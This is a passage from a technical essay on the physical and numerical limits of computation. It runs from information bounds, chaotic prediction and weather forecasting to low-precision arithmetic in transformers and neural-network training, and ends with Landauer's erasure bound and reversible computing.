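number of bits ≤ 2πER ÷ (ħc ln 2)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c the speed of light. Counting mass as energy through E = mc², this is 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram of mass and metre of radius. A one-gram chip inside a sphere of one centimetre radius can therefore hold at most 2.6 × 10^38 bits. If it stored a terabyte, it would be about 25 orders of magnitude below the bound.

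Bekenstein's argument starts from entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in. Apart from a constant factor, entropy is a number of bits. If the system is slowly lowered into a black hole, its entropy disappears from the outside world, so by the second law of thermodynamics the black hole's entropy must grow by at least as much. A black hole's entropy is proportional to its surface area, and the growth in area depends on the energy that falls in. If the system contained more information than the bound allows, total entropy would fall.

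A related limit, the holographic bound, depends only on the area of the surface around a region. Aaronson gives it as 1.4 × 10^69 bits per square metre. For the one-centimetre sphere, this comes to about 1.7 × 10^66 bits. The sphere would reach that figure only if it were a black hole, with slightly more mass than the Earth. Nobody has tested either bound experimentally, but Aaronson considers the holographic bound independent of any particular theory of quantum gravity. An exact real number stored in a finite machine would violate the holographic bound.

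The bounds are much larger than the pointer's 205 bits because they count all the arrangements of everything in the region. A machine could approach them only by spreading its information over an enormous number of parts.

### Reading a frequency

Some proposed computers need exponential precision in a quantity that seems easy to measure. Subset Sum is the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of n given whole numbers add up to a target. The developers of a method called memcomputing built a device that generates waves whose frequencies encode the sums of all 2^n subsets at once. They claimed it could solve the problem in one step, by detecting whether the target's frequency was present.

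Aaronson objects in *Memrefuting* that measuring a frequency to exponential precision takes exponential time. Two waves whose frequencies differ by Δf take 1/Δf seconds to drift one cycle apart. Suppose n is 100, the sums are spread evenly over 2^100 values, and the highest frequency is one gigahertz. Neighbouring frequencies then differ by 8 × 10^(−22) hertz, and their waves take 4 × 10^13 years to drift one cycle apart, about 3,000 times the age of the universe. A computer that tried a billion subsets a second would take just as long to try all 2^100.

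The builder can shorten the measurement by using more energy. If neighbouring frequencies are one hertz apart, a few seconds of listening may be enough, but the highest frequency is then about 10^30 hertz, and a single photon of that frequency carries 840 joules. A stronger signal can also reveal a drift of less than one cycle, but detecting an exponentially small fraction of a cycle takes exponentially many photons. Aaronson concludes that for n = 1,000 the measurement would take either more time than the lifetime of the universe or enough energy to create a black hole. Dividing the signal among 2^1000 frequencies would also leave each with far less than one photon.

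The developers acknowledged that noise limited their machine, but called this a technological limitation that another encoding could overcome. Aaronson replies that they never named one. The objection is strong because it depends only on the number of frequencies, not on the device's construction.

A better algorithm is much more useful here than an exotic machine. In a comment on Aaronson's post, Daniele Micciancio pointed out that a method Schroeppel and Shamir published in 1981 solves Subset Sum in about 2^(n/2) steps. For n = 100, that is about 10^15 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in less than two weeks.

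The 2^n numbers that describe n qubits, called amplitudes, vary continuously, and the physicist Rolf Landauer described quantum parallelism as "a return to analog computation". Aaronson answers that quantum computers don't share the weakness of analog ones, because amplitudes behave more like probabilities than like frequencies. Any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses has a probability of 2^(−100), but nobody has to measure that number to toss the coins. Hardware errors remain a problem, though Deutsch explains that quantum error correction can in principle control them with only a polynomial amount of extra hardware and operations. Deutsch regards a processor as essentially analog until it can use full error correction.

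### Forecasts in a chaotic system

Finite precision also limits prediction. In a chaotic system, a small error in the initial state grows exponentially. The Lyapunov time τ is the time an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. If the initial error is δ and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, the forecast lasts for

T = τ × ln(Δ/δ)

Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the initial data extends a forecast by 2.3 Lyapunov times. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, give the Lyapunov time of the solar system as about 5 million years, so each further correct digit in the planets' positions would add roughly 11.5 million years. If it grew steadily at that rate, an error of one Planck length would reach the distance between the Earth and the Sun in about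 530 million years, much less than the solar system's age of 4.6 billion years. A better algorithm could produce the forecast with less computation, but it could not supply digits missing from the initial data.

Boekholt and colleagues studied how accurately a computer must calculate to simulate three bodies moving under gravity. They simulated 1,212 systems of three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards one another. They ran each simulation until one body escaped, then reversed all the velocities and ran it for the same length of time. Newton's laws work equally well forwards and backwards in time, so an accurate simulation should return to its starting point. If it didn't, numerical errors had grown large enough to change the orbits.

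About half of the systems failed to return when computed to roughly the accuracy of ordinary double-precision arithmetic, which stores some 16 decimal digits. The researchers then increased the accuracy until the error tolerance ε was 10^(−70). The fraction that failed fell slowly, approximately as 1.4 × ε^0.029, so each halving required about ten more decimal digits of accuracy. The longest run took a month.

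Boekholt and colleagues applied this result to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about one parsec from the others. A parsec is 3.3 light years, or roughly 10^51 Planck lengths. At a relative accuracy of 10^(−51), the formula still gives a failure rate of about 5 per cent. A displacement smaller than the Planck length would therefore change the outcome for up to 5 per cent of such systems, which they call fundamentally unpredictable.

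That figure applies to systems with no overall rotation. Boekholt and Portegies Zwart (2023), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II*, expected rotation to make the motion less chaotic but found the opposite. Rotating systems tend to stay together longer, which gives errors more time to grow, and the unpredictable share of black-hole triples rose to about 30 per cent. For triples of dust grains it reached about 50 per cent, because a Planck-length error needs to grow less to reach the size of the system.

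Both studies apply Newton's laws at distances where nobody knows whether they hold, so the word "fundamentally" depends on an untested assumption. This rarely matters in practice, because the gravity of other bodies usually disturbs a triple by more than a Planck length. Not every three-body system is so sensitive, either. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) describes simulations with neighbouring starting positions only 1/320 of a Planck length apart. Regular and chaotic regions both persisted at that scale, and a tiny displacement within a regular region did not change the outcome.

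Statistical predictions can also be accurate when individual ones are not. In the 2020 study, the same starting position could lead to very different lifetimes at low and high accuracy, but a statistical test found no difference between the distributions of lifetimes. Someone who needs only the distribution can therefore use a calculation that takes much less computation.

### Weather forecasts and the two-week limit

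The formula above allows a forecast of any length, given enough digits, but weather may have a stricter limit. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed that errors in the atmosphere grow faster at smaller scales, so no number of digits could extend a forecast past a fixed time. Suppose an error takes four days to spread from 1,000 kilometres to the whole globe, two days from 500 to 1,000 kilometres, one day from 250 to 500, and so on. It will then reach the whole globe in less than eight days, however small it was at the start. Specialists call this the real butterfly effect, and the traditional estimate of the atmosphere's limit is about two weeks.

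In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) challenged that estimate. They used GraphCast, a neural network that learned to forecast from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather based on observations. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they ran a forecast, compared it with the weather that followed, calculated how to change the initial state to reduce the error, and repeated the process many times. The changes, which were about as large as typical errors in estimates of the atmosphere's state, reduced the mean squared error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In a subset of 61 cases, the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days.

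Numerical precision mattered in this experiment too. With 32-bit arithmetic, Vonich and Hakim stopped adjusting the forecasts at 14 days, because longer forecasts required ever finer changes to the initial state. With 64-bit arithmetic, they continued to 32 days, the longest their graphics processor's memory allowed.

The result does not improve real forecasts, because the method needs the later weather to find the right initial state. Vonich and Hakim say they have no way of finding such states in real time. When they added only the average of all their corrections to each initial state, the error over 30 days fell by 1 to 2 per cent.

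Better initial data may also not allow such long forecasts. If the corrections made the initial states more accurate, they should help other models about as much. They reduced the error at four days by 62 per cent in GraphCast but by only 21 per cent in Pangu-Weather, a different network. Some of this gap comes from differences in the models' inputs and resolution, but the corrections probably also compensate for GraphCast's own mistakes.

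A later experiment by the same researchers supports that explanation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the initial state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. Over ten days this reduced the error by 76 per cent, almost as much as the 79 per cent they obtained by adjusting the initial state. A close fit therefore doesn't show whether the model or the initial state was wrong. They then accepted a change to the initial state only if it also improved Pangu-Weather's forecast. GraphCast's improvement from the initial state alone fell from 79 to 31 per cent, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14 to 21 per cent. They now say they are less certain that their 30-day result shows a longer limit of predictability, because some of the adjustments may be overfitting, matching one particular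 sequence of weather without correcting a real error.

These networks also lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace this to training data that leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on Lorenz equations that link 8 slow variables to 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, made forecast errors about seven times smaller than one trained on the complete data, but only the second network reproduced the rapid growth of small errors. The four published versions of Pangu-Weather show a similar trade-off. The version that advances 24 hours per step gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version that advances one hour per step remains useful for only 2 days but shows faster error growth, although it also generates more small-scale variation than the real data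 contain.

Vonich and Hakim instead suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems, because their adjusted forecasts followed the real atmosphere and not another simulation. That would be a good argument if the adjustments were known to correct the initial state, but their later experiment could not establish this. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that leaving out the fine detail is an advantage when forecasting large-scale weather a few days ahead, because a network can learn the detail's average effect without taking on its fast-growing errors.

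## How much precision do neural networks need?

The most accurate three-body simulations described above used 70 decimal digits. Developers usually train large language models with two or three digits, and the newest chips can do arithmetic on numbers with barely one. Halving the number of bits in each number halves the memory needed to store it and, on chips designed for the shorter format, roughly doubles the peak speed of arithmetic. Lower precision has therefore made AI much more efficient, but numbers cannot keep getting shorter.

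### How a computer stores a number

Floating point is a binary version of scientific notation:

number = ± significand × 2^exponent

In a floating-point number, one bit holds the sign and the exponent bits set a power of 2. That power is multiplied by the significand, or mantissa, which is normally at least 1 and less than 2. Because the significand then always begins with 1, the computer stores only the fraction after the point. For example, 6.5 is 1.625 × 2^2, and 1.625 is 1.101 in binary, so the fraction bits begin with 101.

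More exponent bits widen the range, and more fraction bits make the steps finer. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI, has seven fraction bits, which divide each interval between consecutive powers of two into 128 steps. Between 256 and 512 the steps are 2 apart, so BF16 cannot represent 257. In the table, E4M3 means four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Steps between powers of two |
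|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 8.4 million |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 1,024 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

The 4-bit format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Many numbers in a neural network are far smaller than 0.5, so they need rescaling first. Nvidia's NVFP4 format divides the numbers into blocks of 16 and gives each block its own scale, stored in the 8-bit E4M3 format. It also uses one 32-bit scale for the whole array (Hu, Luschi and Balanca, 2026, *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining*). With the block scales, each number takes 4.5 bits.

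Suppose the largest number in a block is 0.03. Dividing it by a scale of 0.005 gives 6, the top of the range. The number 0.011 becomes 2.2, which rounds to 2 and reads back as 0.010, and 0.001 becomes 0.2, which rounds to zero. If the same block also contained 0.3, the scale would have to be 0.05. Then 0.03 would read back as 0.025, and 0.011 would become zero. A single outlier can therefore erase most of the detail in its block.

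### What a transformer can compute in one pass

A transformer, the design behind most large language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by a list of numbers and updates these lists in a fixed number of layers. In each layer, an operation known as attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions. The weight on position j is

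e^(s_j) ÷ (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

where the score s_j measures how relevant position j is.

Precision limits how many positions an attention average can cover. Equal attention to n positions gives each a weight of 1/n. The smallest positive number in E4M3 is 1/512, and positive numbers less than half that size round to zero. If a chip stored attention weights in E4M3, equal attention to more than 1,024 positions would therefore round every weight to zero. In FP16, this would happen above about 33 million positions.

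*Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models* (Li and Cotterell, 2025) identifies exactly which patterns a transformer can recognise if its precision stays constant however long the text is. In the paper's basic model, which has no information about positions, these are the patterns that a finite-state machine can recognise without ever returning to a state it has left. Such a transformer can check whether an "a" came before a "b", but not whether a text contains an odd number of 1s, because that requires switching back and forth between two states. In experiments, trained transformers handled strings longer than those in training perfectly when the pattern was in this class, and consistently made errors when it was not.

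*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys a broader comparison with logic circuits. AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve with a polynomial number of gates and a depth that stays constant as the input grows. TC0 also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. AC0 circuits provably cannot compute a majority. Every problem in TC0 is also in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, but nobody has proved that P is larger.

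With constant precision, a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in AC0. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, the transformer can average over the whole text, and the limit rises to TC0. Logarithmic growth is slow, since 20 bits are enough to number a million positions. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) cites a proof that the TC0 limit still applies when the number of bits grows polynomially. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however precise its numbers are.

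### An equality test that needs every bit

AC0 and TC0 are too coarse to show the effect of reducing precision from 8 bits to 7. Chakrabarti and colleagues found that one bit can determine whether a single-layer transformer can check if two strings of 2p − 1 bits are identical. Some choice of weights works with p bits of fixed-point precision, a format with evenly spaced values, but none works with p − 1 bits. For example, 8 bits of precision are enough to compare 15-bit strings, but 7 are not.

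In the impossibility proof, two people, Alice and Bob, each know one of the strings. Alice may send Bob one message, and Bob must then say whether the strings match. Attention outputs a weighted sum divided by the sum of the weights. Both sums run over all the tokens, so Alice can add up the terms for her own string and send Bob the two subtotals, each p bits long. Bob adds his own terms, divides, and completes the transformer's calculation. If a transformer could pass the test, a message of 2p bits would therefore be enough.

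But Alice must send at least as many bits as her string contains. Otherwise two different strings would produce the same message, and if Bob held one of them, he could not tell whether Alice held it too. At 7 bits of precision, the two subtotals come to 14 bits, one too few for a 15-bit string.

The transformer that succeeds with p bits uses the same fraction. Its numerator compares the first halves of the strings and its denominator compares the second halves, and each equals a known value only if the halves it compares match. The theorem assumes that the input is arranged in a particular way, that the first string, read as a binary number, is never larger than the second, and that the layer has one attention head, which outputs one number.

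A wider layer can make up for low precision. If it has H heads that each output d numbers at p-bit precision, Alice's message can contain H(d + 1)p bits. A layer as wide as those in GPT-3, with 96 heads of 128 numbers each, allows a message of about 50,000 bits even at 4-bit precision, so this argument rules out only comparisons of strings longer than that.

Chakrabarti and colleagues also trained small one-layer transformers with two heads on strings of 15 to 100 bits. At 32-bit precision, accuracy was at least 99.6 per cent. After they rounded the trained networks, average accuracy on 100-bit strings was 95 per cent at 12-bit precision, 94 at 8 bits, 71 at 6 bits and 59 at 4 bits, where guessing would give 50. Further training with the rounding in place brought the 4-bit result to only 60 per cent.

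These results match the bound only loosely. At 8 bits the formula allows a message of 80 bits, so the network cannot be right about every pair of 100-bit strings, yet its accuracy was 94 per cent. At 4 bits the formula allows 40 bits, more than enough for 15-bit strings, but accuracy on those was only 72 per cent. Rounding can damage a trained network well before the theorem makes its task impossible. Accuracy also depends on how the format divides its bits. On 50-bit strings, the 8-bit format with three fraction bits gave 88 per cent accuracy and the one with two gave 59 per cent.

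Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why rounding harms real language models such as BERT, whose score fell from 84.1 to 79.6 per cent when other researchers cut its internal values to 8 bits. But the proof does not cover BERT, which has twelve layers. Nobody knows how to prove a comparable one-bit threshold for networks with several layers, which might compare long strings in pieces.

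### What writing out the steps adds

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can write down intermediate results and use them later. This is called chain of thought. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that a transformer limited to a logarithmic number of chain-of-thought steps can still solve only problems in AC0 or TC0. With logarithmic precision and polynomially many steps, transformers with an idealised form of attention can solve exactly the problems in P. With no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate any Turing machine.

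In these simulations, each written token records one step of the Turing machine: its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to get the head's position, finds the most recent step when the head was there, and reads the symbol written at that step.

The early proofs assumed unlimited precision, though not the uncomputable real weights that would make a network more powerful than a Turing machine. Later constructions needed only logarithmic precision. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) reduced the requirement much further. Almost every value inside its network is close to −1, 0 or 1. The network stores a position in binary, one bit per value. After each attention step, a small subnetwork rounds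 any value within a quarter of −1, 0 or 1 to exactly that number, as a digital circuit restores its voltages.

An earlier construction by Merrill and Sabharwal encodes a position as the direction of a short list of numbers, and neighbouring positions have nearly the same direction. Brösamle and Eckstein calculated that rounding to BF16 makes this network mistake position 7 for position 6. The same error occurs at position 61 with 32-bit numbers and at position 7,875 with 64-bit numbers. In their own construction, BF16 is precise enough for about 10^38 tokens.

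Their network has to grow instead, with more layers and longer lists of numbers as the computation gets longer. The growth is logarithmic, but size still becomes the limit long before precision does. They estimate that a network with GPT-3's 96 layers could handle a context of 65,536 tokens.

Researchers also trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles by writing out a systematic search. A six-layer model did badly when trained on puzzles that needed up to 16,384 tokens. Changing from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic made almost no difference, but adding two layers fixed this. Having the model write regular summaries also helped, because it could then discard its earlier notes. A larger model that wrote summaries solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles, which each took between one and nine million tokens.

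Other results seem to contradict one another. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) proves that a transformer with constant precision and a constant number of parameters can simulate any given Turing machine on inputs of every length. But *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single transformer with finite precision cannot even do arithmetic on inputs of every length.

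The results differ because the 2025 proof lets the context window, the stretch of text the transformer can read at once, grow in proportion to the memory the Turing machine uses, while Qiao and colleagues keep the whole system fixed. In the 2025 proof, the transformer uses the window as a queue, reading old symbols and adding new ones. In the fixed system, the transformer's rounded position codes start to repeat and its attention weights shrink to zero as the text gets longer, so it cannot distinguish some inputs of different lengths. Qiao and colleagues also prove that adding an external memory and simple tools removes this limit. *Position* (2026) describes other systems in which a fixed transformer becomes universal through the way it stores and reloads its context.

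So a transformer can do general computation with very few bits per number if it can take many steps and some form of memory can grow. Neither condition holds in the equality theorem, which is about a single layer of fixed width that must answer in one step.

### Training in four bits

Low precision causes more trouble in training a network than in running it. Each training step has a forward pass, in which the network predicts tokens, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients. These measure how the prediction error, or loss, would change with each weight. Gradients contain many tiny numbers, and if the computer always rounded to the nearest value, it would repeatedly drop the same small contributions.

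One remedy is stochastic rounding. The number 2.2 lies between the 4-bit values 2 and 3, so the computer rounds it up 20 per cent of the time and down 80 per cent, which gives 2.2 on average. Another is to rotate the data randomly before rounding, which spreads an outlier over many numbers. Training normally also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, so small updates can accumulate.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared recipes that combine such techniques. Many of these researchers work for Nvidia, which makes the chips. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters and another with 30 billion, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. After a trillion tokens with the best recipe, training loss was less than 1.2 per cent higher than with 16-bit training for the smaller model, and less than 0.81 per cent higher for the larger.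 Repeated runs differed by at most about 0.06 per cent, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

Both models kept the last 15 per cent of their layers in BF16 instead of using 4-bit arithmetic throughout. When Agrusa and colleagues put all the layers of the 8-billion-parameter model in NVFP4, training became unstable after 300 billion tokens. Short tests would have missed this instability. They also ranked the recipes wrongly, because the order did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

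On the GB200 chips that Hu and colleagues used, 4-bit arithmetic has four times the peak speed of BF16. If all layers take equally long and 15 per cent of them stay in BF16, the whole calculation becomes about 2.8 times as fast. The higher loss with 4-bit arithmetic offsets some of this speedup. Assuming that ten times as much computation reduces the loss by 11 per cent, making up a 1.2 per cent gap takes about 27 per cent more computation. The calculation would then be about 2.2 times as fast overall, before counting the time for rotations and rescaling.

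The need for 16-bit layers may be a weakness of NVFP4 rather than of 4-bit training in general. Hu and colleagues changed only the format of the block scales and the training recipe. Scales are never negative, so the team used the sign bit as a fifth exponent bit, which raised the largest scale from 448 to 61,440. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model of the same design on 189 billion tokens, using 4-bit arithmetic in all 112 eligible matrix multiplications. Its final loss was lower than with Nvidia's standard recipe.

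However, that run stopped well before the 300 billion tokens at which the other model failed. Hu and colleagues ran each configuration once and emulated the new scales in software. They did measure on real hardware how much Nvidia's safeguards slow the model. Without the rotations and the 16-bit layers, the main part of the model processed 21 per cent more tokens per second.

### Where to spend the bits

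A developer can also give the two passes different precisions. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, trained models of 280 to 910 million parameters in 375 runs and fitted a formula for the final loss L:

L = (A(ρ_N N)^(−α) + B(ρ_D D)^(−β))^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that no model can avoid, while A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. Rounding in the forward pass acts like shrinking the model by the factor ρ_N, and rounding in the backward pass acts like shrinking the data by the factor ρ_D. A larger model or more data can make up for both effects. ε_f and ε_b are errors from the forward and backward passes that remain no matter how large the training run is.

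A one-weight example shows how such an error arises. Suppose the loss is (w − 1/4)^2 but the forward pass rounds w to a whole number. The best whole number is 0, with a loss of 1/16. Training adjusts a precise copy of w to move the rounded weight towards 1/4. This repeatedly carries the copy back and forth across the rounding boundary at 1/2, so the rounded weight cycles through 1, 0, 0, 0. The average loss is 3/16, and more training does not reduce it.

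In tests on a 430-million-parameter model, using NVFP4 only in the forward pass raised the loss by 0.94 to 1.22 per cent, and using it only in the backward pass raised it by 0.32 to 0.72 per cent. The backward pass also accounts for about two thirds of the operations. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the backward pass to 4 bits first and using any extra precision in the forward pass. Within the backward pass, the first and last layers need the most precision. With half of the layers in 4 bits, the loss rose by 33 per cent of the full increase when the outer layers stayed in 8 bits, and by 71 per cent when the middle layers did.

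Earlier scaling laws implied that the best precision does not depend on the size of the training run. In this one, the best precision rises with the size of the run because ε_f and ε_b do not shrink as the other terms do. If 8-bit arithmetic is 1.8 times as fast as 16-bit and 4-bit is three times as fast, the best precision rises from 4 to 8 bits at around 10^20 FLOP for the forward pass and around 5 × 10^22 FLOP for the backward pass. The largest language models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so on these assumptions they should use 8 bits in both passes.

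The evidence is better for the forward error than for the backward one. Removing ε_f from the formula tripled its squared error on Kim and colleagues' held-out test runs, whereas removing ε_b increased it by only 9 per cent. Their largest run took only about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, so the change at 5 × 10^22 FLOP is an extrapolation by a factor of 250. Larger runs by Agrusa and colleagues offer some support, since the gap to 16-bit training kept growing when all layers used 4 bits.

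### What is left below four bits

Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers made each number eight times shorter. Going from 4 bits to 1 would make it at most four times shorter, or 4.5 times if NVFP4's block scales were also removed. A one-bit weight can still take one of two values, such as −1 and 1, and researchers have trained networks with such weights. If the average falls below one bit per weight, some weights have to share values or be removed. This can be useful compression, but it leaves the network with fewer independent weights.

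Multiplication has even less left to gain. Multiplying two significands digit by digit takes 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products in FP32, 64 in BF16, 16 in E4M3 and 4 in the 4-bit format. One-bit numbers would need a single product, so at most a factor of four remains of the original 576. The additions shrink less, because a sum of 4,096 products that are each −1 or 1 can range from −4,096 to 4,096, which takes 14 bits to store exactly.

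How much a developer can still gain from lower precision therefore depends on the precision they use now. Cutting weights to one bit each could make them up to 16 times smaller if they are stored in 16 bits, but only about four times smaller if they are already in 4 bits. Training in 4 bits instead of 16 raises peak speed at most fourfold on current chips, or about twofold if large runs turn out to need 8 bits. Once weights take one bit each, further savings must come from using fewer weights or fewer operations.

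## How much energy must a computation use?

Shorter numbers and fewer operations save energy. How much they can save depends on the minimum energy per operation, and physics sets no such minimum for arithmetic or logic in general. It sets one only for erasing information, about 3 × 10^(−21) joules per random bit at room temperature. A computation that erases almost nothing could therefore use very little energy, though it would need more memory and time.

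### The Landauer bound

*Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) traces the question to lectures that John von Neumann gave in 1948. In 1961 Rolf Landauer answered that a computer must release heat whenever it discards information. We can work out how much heat by considering a box that contains a single gas molecule.

If the molecule is in the left half, the box stores a 0, and if it is in the right half, a 1. Nobody knows which, so the bit is random. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. To do this, one slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule has to be in the left half. The molecule keeps hitting the piston, and its average pressure in a volume v is kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. Compressing the gas from volume V to V/2 therefore takes the work

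W = ∫ (kT/v) dv, from V/2 to V, = kT ln 2

The surroundings keep the temperature constant, so the molecule's average energy does not change and all of this work leaves the box as heat. This amount of heat, called the Landauer bound, is 2.9 × 10^(−21) joules at 300 kelvin. Erasing a terabyte of random data would release at least 2.3 × 10^(−8) joules. The one-femtojoule memory cell in the earlier comparison of analog and digital storage uses about 350,000 times the bound.

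The second law of thermodynamics prevents any other device from doing better. A random bit has two equally likely states and an entropy of k ln 2. After erasure it has one state and no entropy. Total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which takes at least kT ln 2 of heat when they are at temperature T.

Erasing a predictable bit takes less. A bit that is 1 with probability p has an entropy, in bits, of

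H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

and the minimum heat is H(p) × kT ln 2. For a fair coin H is 1. For a bit that is 1 only once in a thousand times it is 0.011, and for a bit that is certainly 0 there is nothing to erase.

The figure of kT ln 2 also depends on the two states being the same size. If the 0 side takes up 71 per cent of the box, pushing the molecule into it takes 0.34 kT, about half the usual amount, while pushing it into the smaller side takes 1.24 kT. Rai and Das (2025), in *Improving the efficiency of finite-time memory erasure with potential barrier shaping*, simulated memories with unequal states and found that erasure can release less than kT ln 2. This does not violate the second law, which limits the change in total entropy rather than the heat per bit.

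### The 2012 experiment

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) gives the full account of the first direct test, which the three researchers and their colleagues published in 2012. The heat was far too small to measure with a thermometer, so they calculated it from the motion of a glass bead two micrometres wide in water. A laser beam jumped between two spots about a micrometre apart 10,000 times a second, so the bead behaved as if there were two traps side by side. A bead in the left trap represented 0, and a bead in the right trap represented 1.

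At full power, the energy barrier between the traps was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have crossed it about once every 3,000 seconds. To erase the bit, the researchers first reduced the laser power over one second, which lowered the barrier to about 2.2 kT. They then moved the water past the traps at a steadily increasing speed, so that the flow pushed the bead towards the 0 trap. Finally, they stopped the flow and raised the barrier again. Half of the runs started in each trap, and the researchers used the same procedure for both.

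The heat in each run is the drag force times the distance the bead moved, summed along its path. The researchers averaged this heat over a few hundred runs per setting. As they slowed the erasure, the average fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

The test had two weaknesses. The researchers did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which they estimated from simulations at about 10 per cent of the bound. The bead also ended in the right trap at most 95 per cent of the time, because it could escape while the barrier was still rising. Imperfect erasure has a lower bound. If it succeeds with probability p, the minimum heat is

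kT × [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

which is 0.49 kT at 95 per cent, compared with 0.69 kT for perfect erasure. Bérut and colleagues therefore also counted successes at the moment the flow stopped, and with strong flows these reached 100 per cent. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer still called the experiment a test of partial erasure. They ran their own test with a feedback system that imitated the two traps, and it too approached the bound when erasure was slow.

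### Computing without erasing

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts fast gas molecules from slow ones. This would create a temperature difference without any work, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. Léon Brillouin thought that the demon must use energy to acquire information. Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that the demon can in principle measure and remember without using energy, but that clearing its memory for the next round takes at least as much energy as it has gained.

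The same distinction applies to logic gates. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so its input can always be recovered from its output, and it need not release any heat. An AND gate outputs 0 for three of its four possible inputs. If it replaces two random input bits with its output, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 0.81, and the gate must release at least 1.19 kT ln 2 of heat. But an AND gate that keeps both inputs and writes the answer into an empty third bit loses no information. Michael Frank's *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes an experiment in which researchers moved charge through a resistor without erasing known information, and the heat could be much less than kT ln 2.

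Landauer expected most real computations to need many irreversible steps. In 1973 Bennett showed how to avoid them through reversible computing, in which every step can be undone and nothing has to be erased along the way. His machine runs the original computation and records on a separate tape what it needs to undo each step. At the end it copies the answer onto a blank tape, a step that is also reversible. It then runs the computation backwards, using the record to undo each step and clearing the record as it goes, until only the input and the answer remain.

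The method roughly doubles the number of steps, but it may need a unit of memory for each step of the original computation. At one bit per step, a run of 10^15 steps would need a 125-terabyte record, even if the original program used only a few kilobytes.

Bennett published a method in 1989 that saves occasional checkpoints instead of a computation's whole history. To cover two segments, the machine runs the first and saves the result, runs the second and saves that, and then runs the first backwards to clear the earlier checkpoint, which makes three runs. By treating pairs of segments the same way, then pairs of pairs and so on, the machine can cover 1,024 segments in 3^10 = 59,049 runs. That is 58 times the work, but the machine never holds more than about 11 checkpoints. *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits* (Condon, Doty and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody knows whether every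 computation has a reversible version that increases both time and memory by only a constant factor.

The input is still in memory when the computation ends. Clearing it reversibly requires a way to compute the input from the answer, and for some functions no efficient way is known. Without one, the machine has to erase the input. For a 1,000-bit input, the minimum energy for the whole computation is then 1,000 kT ln 2, even if it takes a billion steps.

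A reversible machine also needs something to move it forwards. With no driving force, it wanders back and forth at random and takes about t² moves to complete t steps, or 10^18 moves for a billion steps. Bennett's solution was to use a little energy on each step, much less than kT ln 2. The total energy is again proportional to the number of steps, but the designer can reduce it by running the computation more slowly.

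### Heat that can be recovered

The kT ln 2 of work used to erase a bit can be recovered, although popular accounts often say it is lost for good. If one slowly lets the piston in the box back out, the gas takes in heat from its surroundings, pushes the piston and returns the whole kT ln 2 as work. The bit is then random again. Because all the work came back, the erasure was thermodynamically reversible, even though it was logically irreversible, meaning that nobody can work out the bit's old value.

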